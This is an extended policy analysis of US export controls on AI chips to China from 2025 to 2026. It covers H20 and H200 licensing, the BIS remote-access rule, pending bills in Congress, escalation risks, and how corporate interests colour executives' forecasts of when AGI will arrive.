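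Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Triolo fears the same, because he thinks neither the United States nor China would let the other reach AGI first without responding. Nobody will know exactly how close a company is to AGI, so one government might attack a data centre on a mistaken guess.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He describes a worse danger, that a government might then start a war, even with incomplete information, because it thought its rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The superpowers had years during the Cold War to work out rules of deterrence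 and open lines of communication, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a US company automates almost all remote work in early 2026, when the US has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the US agrees to slow down and let China verify that it has. Because China has so few chips, the monitoring applies mostly to the US. Someone who wants to win the race would consider this a terrible result of a large chip lead, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might welcome it, since a deal is easier to verify when one side has most of the chips.

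The political scientist James Fearon answers Brundage in the same collection. He argues that even very advanced AI couldn't reliably find and destroy all of a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its behaviour at random and keep systems off computer networks. If he is right, China could still deter an American attack and would have less reason to strike first.

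That is reassuring only if China's leaders agree with him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe about a technology, and suggests three ways to avert attacks. A country can protect its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival transparency or shared technology. Threats work poorly against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Selling chips could help reassure China, but so could inspections, which wouldn't give China more computing power.

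Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do. In her view, faster and more open development would shorten that period, and governments could track chips and energy use to see what others were building. Openness would help, but countries in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress.

All of these dangers come from America's lead, and the controls produce only part of it. In his CSIS paper, Harithas calls the controls one half of a strategy, with American industrial policy and partnerships as the other half. If Washington dropped the controls and kept investing at the same rate, America's lead over China would shrink but still be substantial. People who take these risks seriously have at least as much reason to want slower AI development in America as to want chip sales to China.

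### Whether controls spoil talks on safety

Triolo says that American policy has blocked progress towards international safety rules, which can't work without China. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that America could create the race it fears. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, America may be in World Two, where it can comfortably slow down for safety, but could bring about World One by acting as if China were already racing. Sullivan describes China as putting production and scale first, which fits World Two better than World One.

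The talks of 2026 are some evidence against Triolo's claim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US and Chinese governments agreed in May that safety measures are important and planned their first official dialogue on AI for September. Amodei also credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. All of this happened while Washington was still keeping the best US chips from China. These steps are small, though, and none of them limits what either country can build.

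New controls may damage talks more than old ones. BIS issued its remote-access rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen in November. The summit ended without an extension of the trade truce that expires in January, as Chris Miller notes in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026). The two sides may have disagreed for reasons other than the rule, and the failure to extend a trade truce doesn't show that talks on AI safety have failed.

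Controls could also support an agreement to limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparing for a deal by tracking AI chips, keeping export controls flexible and confining advanced chipmaking to a small group of countries. Two governments that had agreed to limit training would need to know where the large clusters were, which is easier when few countries make the chips. Controls also give Washington something to trade. Triolo's offer to ease controls on chips for running models is valuable to Beijing only while those controls are in force.

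Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls." Xiang Ligang complains that Cold War treaties had to offer something to both sides, and that Amodei hasn't explained what China would get.

### Which disagreements are about dates

One can find out whether two people disagree about when superintelligence will arrive by asking what export controls each would want if they both learned it was 20 years away.

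Amodei and Brookings would disagree much less about export controls if they agreed on how close superintelligence is. Brookings accepts that a blockade might make sense if it is close, and Amodei's urgency depends on superintelligence being close.

Amodei and Triolo already had similar timelines in 2025, but they disagree about how China would respond to being well behind. Amodei expects it to negotiate, while Triolo fears that it will lash out. Triolo and Brookings both favour selling more chips, but their positions should diverge on news of faster AI progress, because it weakens Brookings' case and makes Triolo's more pressing.

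Sullivan and Brookings would still disagree if superintelligence were further away, because they dispute how much computing power matters in an ordinary rivalry and whether controls help Chinese chipmakers. Brookings expects increasingly capable Chinese chips to replace the American ones that the controls block. Sullivan replies that Beijing had made its own chip industry a top priority before anyone in Washington was considering the controls.

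Huang's position is the hardest to classify, since he says AGI has already arrived. According to Rhodium Group, he treats AI that improves itself as another step in normal development, while Anthropic sees a point at which the leader could pull decisively ahead. Huang and Amodei could therefore agree on when AI will start building its own successors and still disagree about whether to sell China the chips.

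## Decisions on chip sales to China and remote access, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration restricted H20 sales to China, allowed them again, approved sales of the much stronger H200, and then limited the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Officials cited supercomputers, trade, jobs, American leadership in AI and military risk as their reasons. They did not give a date for AGI, although the last rule uses "super intelligence" throughout.

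### The H20, restricted and released

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors six days later and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. According to its filing, officials were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That worry dates from the 2022 controls, which restricted supercomputer parts partly because supercomputers help to design weapons. Amodei had asked for a ban on the H20 in January, but his reason was that powerful AI was two years away.

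The restriction lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. He also tied the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and said Nvidia would have to pay 15 percent of its revenue from the chip in return for the licences.

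Lutnick's remark about addiction is the lock-in argument, whose benefits take years to appear. The magnets have nothing to do with AI progress. Someone who expected AGI within two years could still have made this trade, but only after deciding that the magnets were worth more than the computing power, and Lutnick offered no such comparison. His ranking of the chips did not help with that comparison either, because it was based on age and processing speed, while the H20's strength is its memory.

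### The H200 and the 25 percent

ABC News traces the next easing to Trump's summit with Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwells. On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that 25 percent of the proceeds would go to the United States. He said the deal would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and would not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

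Allowing sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20, ended the idea of selling China only the fourth-best chip after less than five months. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. If an H200 costs $30,000, the Treasury gets $7,500 for each one sold to China, revenue it forgoes when BIS refuses a sale.

None of Trump's reasons depends on when AI will reach human level. Withholding Blackwell and Rubin chips could be read as a precaution against a decisive breakthrough, but any seller who wanted to stay a generation ahead of the customer would do the same.

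### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fall below limits on both total processing performance and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
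|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| *Limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |

BIS evidently set the first limit just above AMD's chip. In 2023 BIS had measured only processing, which let the H20 through, and the limit on memory closes that gap.

A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter's total shipments of it to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H800 and H20 were, has no American sales and so no allowance. For the H200 the allowance could be large. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. Huawei's whole output for 2026 is worth about 880,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, and an H200 has the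 same processing power as an H100, so those 500,000 chips would increase the supply by

500,000 / 880,000 ≈ 57%

That would shorten America's lead by about four months, using the earlier formula and assuming fourfold yearly progress. The allowance applies to each product separately, so AMD's chip would have its own. It stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

The exporter had to certify several other things:

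- Sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from every shipment.

The first of these addresses the complaint that scarce chips should go to American labs. The last one also means that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, have to pass through American customs on their way to China, because only exports that leave from the United States qualify for the easier review. The Constitution forbids a tax on exports but allows a tariff on imports, and Trump called his 25 percent a tariff.

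Oddly, the rule also treated a Chinese company's data centres differently depending on their location. A company applying for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai could get case-by-case review, but BIS would still start from a presumption of denial if the same company applied for a data centre it owned in Malaysia.

BIS said it was acting to preserve America's technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. The conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" America's. That standard is much lower than the one Anthropic wants. It would allow China to have 90 percent of America's computing power, which by Anthropic's reasoning would be a disaster. BIS did not say how large a lead America needed or by what year.

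### What was licensed and what arrived

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year because of the change. US law keeps individual licences confidential, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies and the press. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned anything from these chips and did not know whether the Chinese government would allow them into the country.

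Washington's permission was not enough for a sale, because Beijing was discouraging purchases. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia halted its H200 sales to China in November, after Huang's short-lived resignation.

Because of this slow start and the usual delay between buying chips and releasing a model, the 2026 model gap is almost no help in judging whether the sales were wise.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

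By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of November 19, 2026, tightened controls. It covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over a network. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere abroad, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule doesn't require a licence for the renting itself.

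Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760

or about 330 Blackwells. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. A lab renting 760 of them could repeat that in about five months. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take it more than ten years. The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out training at the frontier and high enough to leave room for smaller projects.

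BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so spreading a Chinese customer across several of them doesn't avoid the limit. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data between each other. Separate sites without such links might each stay below the threshold. They would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but they could work well for running finished models.

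The licence requirement can also apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Jakarta buys them for local customers and takes on a large Chinese client a year later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such clients have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of those older arrangements contestable.

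BIS also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption requires monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so the American company is still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

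BIS left a gap by exempting commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for social-media users. ByteDance runs one of the largest, and the same chips can train a language model, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are used for as well as who rents them. The restriction applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. McGuire describes a similar gap in the sales rules, which let Chinese firms in America buy the chips without a licence.

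Under the rule, BIS will review applications case by case, as it does for the H200, so the effect depends on how many it approves. McGuire also says that the rule "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of the chips it can't buy, but it doesn't ban these rentals outright. Together, the January and November rules make it harder for a Chinese lab to rent Blackwells in Malaysia, though it may still be able to buy H200s in China.

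The official reasons were again about military and intelligence uses. BIS listed weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It called the restriction a "logical extension" of the ban on selling the same chips to the same companies.

Politics probably influenced the timing more than any forecast did. Stan notes that the rule came a week after the Megaspeed scandal led Huang to resign. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department push back against criticism. Because the rule was long awaited, the scandal can explain why it came out that week but not why officials wanted it. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was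 not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

### "Super intelligence" chips

BIS's announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Anyone following the debate about timelines could take this as an official statement that superintelligence is here or about to arrive.

According to the rule's first footnote, the government now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", under Executive Order 14434. Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes it as setting the government's preferred term for official documents and communications. The same H200 chip was an "AI commodity" in January and would be an "SI item" in November.

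The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That deadline fell on November 28, nine days after the remote-access rule took effect. The rule's use of the term therefore doesn't set a threshold of ability or indicate when AI will reach one. It also makes official texts harder to search, since government mentions of superintelligence will rise suddenly in the autumn of 2026 just because the order changed the wording.

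### Three bills in search of a vehicle

BIS can reverse any of these decisions as easily as it made them. Members of Congress from both parties want to put some of the limits into law through three bills.

According to McGuire, the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Representative Brian Mast introduced the bill in December 2025. He also wanted Congress to be able to review and block chip licences, much as it can block arms sales.

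The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Among other things, it would ban exports to China of all ASML immersion lithography machines, which SMIC relies on. To do this, the US government would need the Dutch government's cooperation or would have to invoke the foreign direct product rule.

The Chip Security Act would require some chips to report their location, which Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) describes as a requirement for location trackers. This would make smuggling easier to notice, though a tracker can't show who is using a chip over a network. Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips should have no back doors or remote off-switches. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed back doors and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A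 measure against smuggling could therefore also reduce the legal sales that diffusion advocates want.

The bills' supporters hope to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump wants more money for defense and for the war with Iran, so he would have to sign the act with almost anything in it.

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that all three were set to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a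 couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. On December 5 McGuire thought Congress would probably pass all three by the end of the year. Both men want the measures to pass, which may make them optimistic. None of the three was law as of December 5.

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. A few weeks later BIS required a similar promise to American buyers as a condition of selling H200s to China, so Nvidia had to accept part of what the act would have required to sell them there.

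In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) asks Congress to leave the chip measures out of the bill to avoid harming the industry. The Chinese embassy also wants them left out, and told Chow that it rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill. Beijing's opposition suggests that it expects the measures to hurt China, although it has denounced weaker controls in much the same language.

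### What an 18-month ban implies

If the AI OVERWATCH Act took effect at the end of 2026, its minimum ban on Blackwell sales would last until the middle of 2028. That could satisfy a supporter of controls who expects powerful AI in 2027 or 2028. The ban would also protect America for somewhat longer than 18 months, because chips sold in mid-2028 would take another 12 to 30 months to produce a new Chinese model.

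The three invented forecasts from the discussion of delays show how much the length of the ban depends on the timeline.

| Chance that AGI arrives | Early (2028) | Middle (2032) | Late (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the 18 months | 36% | 6% | 1% |
| Before newly sold Blackwells could yield a model | 61–80% | 15–31% | 3–8% |

The ban covers most of the period that matters if the early forecast is right, but almost none of it if the late one is. A lawmaker who believed the late forecast and feared Chinese AI would want a much longer ban.

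A ban of 18 months fits Nvidia's release cycle as well as it fits the early forecast, since Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two. The H200 reached its first customers in the second quarter of 2024, about a year and a half before Trump cleared it for China. By mid-2028 Blackwell will be at least three years old, and Rubin will have overtaken it. A lawmaker who wants China to stay a generation or two behind could choose 18 months without any opinion about AGI, so the length of the ban does not show that Congress has adopted the early forecast.

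McGuire gives the act a more ordinary purpose, to prevent "backsliding". BIS already refuses to allow Blackwell chip sales to China, so the act would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy. But the minimum ban would expire about seven months before Trump leaves office, and he could then approve the sales.

The generational view also leaves out the fact that better methods make old chips more useful. If methods improve fourfold each year, a Blackwell that China bought in mid-2028 would do eight times as much as one does today, though it would be further behind the best American chip. The ban preserves a relative lead, but it helps much less if the danger comes from any country reaching a fixed level of ability.

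### The motives lawmakers name

Distrust of Nvidia was the most prominent theme of the December hearings. Two House committees questioned Huang on December 1, before his Senate testimony, and ABC News reported that lawmakers found that his account differed from that of Nvidia's general counsel. Marketplace says the affair revived the bills.

The push for the three bills began before the scandal, so the scandal can't have prompted it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and the plan to put all three bills into the defense bill was public in July, four months before the scandal. Nvidia's troubles may still determine whether the bills pass.

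Smuggling is a more plausible original motive, since the Chip Security Act makes sense only as a response to it, and McGuire calls the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish. But smuggling is a reason to enforce a ban and can't explain why Congress wants one. Lawmakers mostly justify the ban itself by citing military power. Mast compares chip sales to arms sales, treating the chips as something close to weapons, and his argument applies whether the AI they run is superhuman or only good at picking targets.

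Near-term AGI has come up in Congress. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with. Her question was about losing control, and chip sales to China are only one part of that problem. The day before Huang's Senate hearing, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. McGuire says this underscored what was at stake in Huang's answers, but the urgency in this case comes from what AI can already do.

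The contents of the package also suggest that its backers expect a long rivalry. If they were planning for AGI in 2028, they would care most about rented chips and about keeping Blackwells out of China. A new ban on chipmaking machines would be one of their lowest priorities, because it would take about five years to affect Chinese models. The package includes the Blackwell ban, but it gives equal prominence to the machine ban, the MATCH Act.

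Lawmakers' silence about when AGI might arrive is weak evidence of what they believe. A senator who expects superintelligence in two years may still prefer to talk about smuggling, a crime that voters understand. Talk of military use can also express the same fear, since BIS's list of dangers, from new weapons to cyberattacks, overlaps heavily with Amodei's. The record does establish that officials and lawmakers found enough public reasons to tighten or loosen these rules without a forecast of AGI.

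## The speakers' interests and the record of their dates

Many of the AGI forecasts in this dispute come from company executives, whose firms gain or lose money depending on who can buy chips.

### What the companies gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so controls that slow those labs protect its sales, and a crackdown on distillation protects its product. It also buys chips, which are in short supply. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), customers' forecasts point to a doubling of Nvidia's revenue next year, but it can supply enough for growth of only about 70 percent. If this year's sales are 100, next year's demand is 200 and supply is 170, so about 15 percent of demand goes unmet. Blocking chip sales to China leaves slightly more supply for other buyers, including Anthropic.

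The competitive motive may be weaker than it looks. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. He had a reason to tell potential customers this, but if it's true, Anthropic was losing little business to Chinese labs at the time.

Nvidia earns money on every chip it is allowed to sell, but very little of that money now comes from China. In the quarter it reported in August 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. The margins on those shipments were below its average, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. China matters to Nvidia mostly for the years after the shortage ends, when it will need enough buyers to use all the capacity its suppliers are adding.

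Nvidia's interest in the American labs is far larger. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia cites revenue of $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt for its current and next generations, which would make those commitments worth $300 billion to $480 billion. The labs can't pay such sums from their own income, so Nvidia gains when investors believe that AI is about to transform the economy.

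Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it would profit from the growth of a company that lobbies against Nvidia's sales to China. Amodei is criticising a supplier his company needs. Huang told investors that two of the labs would probably go public soon. Going public would give their executives a reason to encourage talk of powerful AI, whatever they think about China.

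American cloud companies want to build data centres abroad, where Nvidia also supplies their competitors. Nvidia told investors that countries give land and power to regional cloud companies in ways they never would to a foreign giant, and named YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia as an example. The November rule exempts American companies from its licence requirement for Malaysia, so Nvidia can lose a sale there while Microsoft or Amazon gains a customer.

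### Where the other developers stand

Not all the companies that build leading models share Anthropic's position on chip controls. OpenAI's March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan would have kept China in the group of countries that couldn't buy advanced chips, but let more countries into the group that could buy them freely. That suits OpenAI, which has plans for a data centre on the Emirati campus. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he doubted that chip controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways round the controls.

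Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the diffusion rule's caps on the middle group of countries and keep its security standards. Later that year Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act and its priority for American buyers. Both positions fit the interests of a cloud company that builds abroad and has to wait for chips like other buyers.

Google told the White House in March 2025 that it shared the diffusion rule's security aims but that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. Google has its own AI chips, so it has less to fear from a shortage of Nvidia's, and it owns a stake in Anthropic, so it stands to gain if Anthropic succeeds.

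Meta has argued mainly about models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China and would only put America and its allies at a disadvantage. By August 2026 Nvidia was listing Meta among the developers of leading closed models, so Meta no longer seems to apply that argument to everything it builds.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AGI soon, but they disagree about chip exports, mostly about sales to third countries. OpenAI has been much less concerned than Anthropic about where American chips go, so companies that expect AGI soon don't necessarily favor the same chip policy.

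Money has even depended on the definition of AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, describes a 2019 agreement under which Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any model short of AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. Their 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, so a highly capable but unprofitable model would not qualify.

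### How much an interest should count

An interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Suppose a disinterested expert would say "AGI is near" 80 percent of the time if it were near and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts at 50 percent should move to 80 percent on hearing it. An executive who profits from the belief might say it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent if it weren't. Hearing the executive say it should move the listener only to

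0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

If the same executive said that AGI was not near, the listener's probability that it is near should drop to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 percent. A statement against the speaker's interest is therefore stronger evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing at stake.

None of this applies to an argument whose steps anyone can check. Amodei's claim that a billion dollars of trade is easier to hide than a hundred billion is as good or bad as it would be from a professor. His claim that powerful AI is two years away rests partly on what he sees inside his company, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust him. They can ask:

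- Did the speaker hold the view before it paid?
- Does the speaker ever argue against their own interest?
- Does the date change with the audience?

### Amodei's dates

Amodei's belief in rapid progress is older than Anthropic. He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, when they worked at OpenAI. In July 2023, well before DeepSeek became a prominent competitor, he asked a Senate subcommittee to secure the AI supply chain, including chips. Anthropic was already raising money on the promise of powerful AI by then, so this record is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right.

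Amodei does argue against his company's interest, though more on safety than on chips. In June 2026 he asked for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release. He also suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for income support if AI destroys jobs. A regulator that can stop Anthropic from selling its best model could seriously hurt its business, although the testing rules might also help it, since a rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small rival. On chips, his advice matches his company's interest almost completely, so his candour elsewhere is evidence that he is honest, but not that the policy is right.

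The table lists his dates. The January 2026 figure comes from his essay on the risks of powerful AI, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

| Stated in | Threshold | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026-2027 | "Most likely" |
| January 2026 | More capable than everyone | 1-2 years, so 2027 or early 2028 | "May" |
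| May 2026 (Anthropic) | Transformative AI | Arrived by 2028 | "Expect" |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | After 1-2 more years of scaling, so mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely" |

The move from 2026 to 2028 is a slip of less than two years. Anthropic gave 2028 as a year by which transformative AI would have arrived, which allows for arrival in 2027. Semafor summarised the January 2026 essay as saying such AI could be two years away, which is the later end of the essay's range.

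Amodei's date has slipped somewhat. In January 2026 he said powerful AI was one to two years away, and in June he was still saying so. A five-month slip is within the imprecision of "a year or two", and both forecasts assumed that progress would continue on trend. But if he is still saying one to two years in 2028, listeners should stop treating it as a forecast.

The audience seems to make little difference to the dates he and his company give. They gave similar dates to the White House, to newspaper readers and in long essays, and he gave his widest range, "at the latest, 2030", to ChinaTalk's specialist listeners. His forecasts about jobs vary more. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos he predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs within five years, while the essay that Axios quotes limits the prediction to entry-level jobs. The difference may come from Fortune's paraphrase.

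### Huang's statements on AGI

According to Verdict, Huang told an economic forum at Stanford in March 2024 that if AGI meant passing human tests, AI would do well on every one within about five years. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute that hosted the forum, quotes his condition that "you need to know what the definition of success is." His forecast had a threshold and a date, and he called it a guess.

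Two years later Huang said that AGI had arrived, but he was answering to Lex Fridman's definition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asked when an AI could "essentially do your job", which he defined as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He explained that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. An AI agent, he said, might build a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents for, and the business might close soon afterwards.

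Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman had opened by defining AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, so by that definition Huang was saying that AGI did not exist.

| Date | Audience | Meaning of AGI | Huang's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Stanford forum | Doing well on every human test | "in five years time" |
| March 2026 | Fridman's podcast | Starting and running a billion-dollar technology company | "I think we've achieved AGI" |
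| August 26, 2026 | Nvidia's investors | None given | Achieved "for many tasks" |
| September 6, 2026 | Public, on X | None given | "AGI has arrived" |
| December 3, 2026 | Senate committee, written statement | None | No mention of AGI |

On the August call, an analyst asked how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for chips. Huang said demand would rise further and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later, he announced that AGI had been reached. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Texas, and that Nvidia holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, but adds that none of this makes the claim false.

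Huang does worse than Amodei on the checks. Nvidia has profited from enthusiasm about AI throughout the period, so there is no earlier view to compare. His remark about agents building Nvidia went against the hype. Declaring that AGI had arrived also made it harder to argue for selling China the chips that produced it, though it helped him with investors and customers. His position changed with the audience. He treated AGI as a milestone that didn't matter with one audience, announced it to another, and left it out when senators were asking about China. The hearing was mainly about smuggling, which may explain the omission.

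OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more persuasive. On the day of Huang's post, he published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A slowdown would cost OpenAI money, so his claim that the models are becoming dangerously capable deserves extra weight.

### The forecasts in December 2026

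In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines powerful AI with a checklist. It should be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It should also be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, write difficult software from scratch, and do anything a person can do through a computer.

AI has produced the predicted theorems, sooner than most people expected, and much of the predicted software. By June, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei's prediction at Davos that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year therefore looks accurate for writing code but less accurate for the whole job, because people still decide what to build and check the results. There is no comparable evidence for the predicted novels.

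General competence is harder to judge. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7 percent with the standard version. Even the lower score is remarkable, because the test was only six months old. The test's makers still said there wasn't yet evidence for AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg he had spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, while it moved his playlists between music services.

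Halperin would look for signs of AGI in interest rates, because bond investors lose money if they are wrong. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so 10 percent growth would push them towards 10 percent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres. He also cites a finding by two MIT economists that long-term Treasury yields have fallen slightly around major model releases. Bond investors can miss a technical change as easily as anyone else, and these observations date from September, before some of the autumn's most striking results.

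AI isn't yet smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, but Amodei's original forecast could still come true, since his range runs to the end of 2027. Huang's 2024 forecast runs to 2029 and is well on course. His 2026 declarations are true of some tasks but false by most researchers' definitions.

The argument for export controls didn't depend on AI arriving in exactly 2026 or 2027. Controls usually take 12 to 30 months to have an effect, so the H20 ban that Amodei wanted in January 2025 would have started to weaken Chinese models between January 2026 and July 2027. An arrival in 2028 would only have given the ban more time to work.

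The number of chips matters more to his argument than the year. Huang said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. By BIS's measure, 100,000 Blackwells equal about 230,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei's chips perform worse in practice, and a lab needs many more chips for research than for one training run. But if Astra is AGI, AGI took far fewer than the millions of chips Amodei predicted, and keeping it from China through export controls would be much harder.
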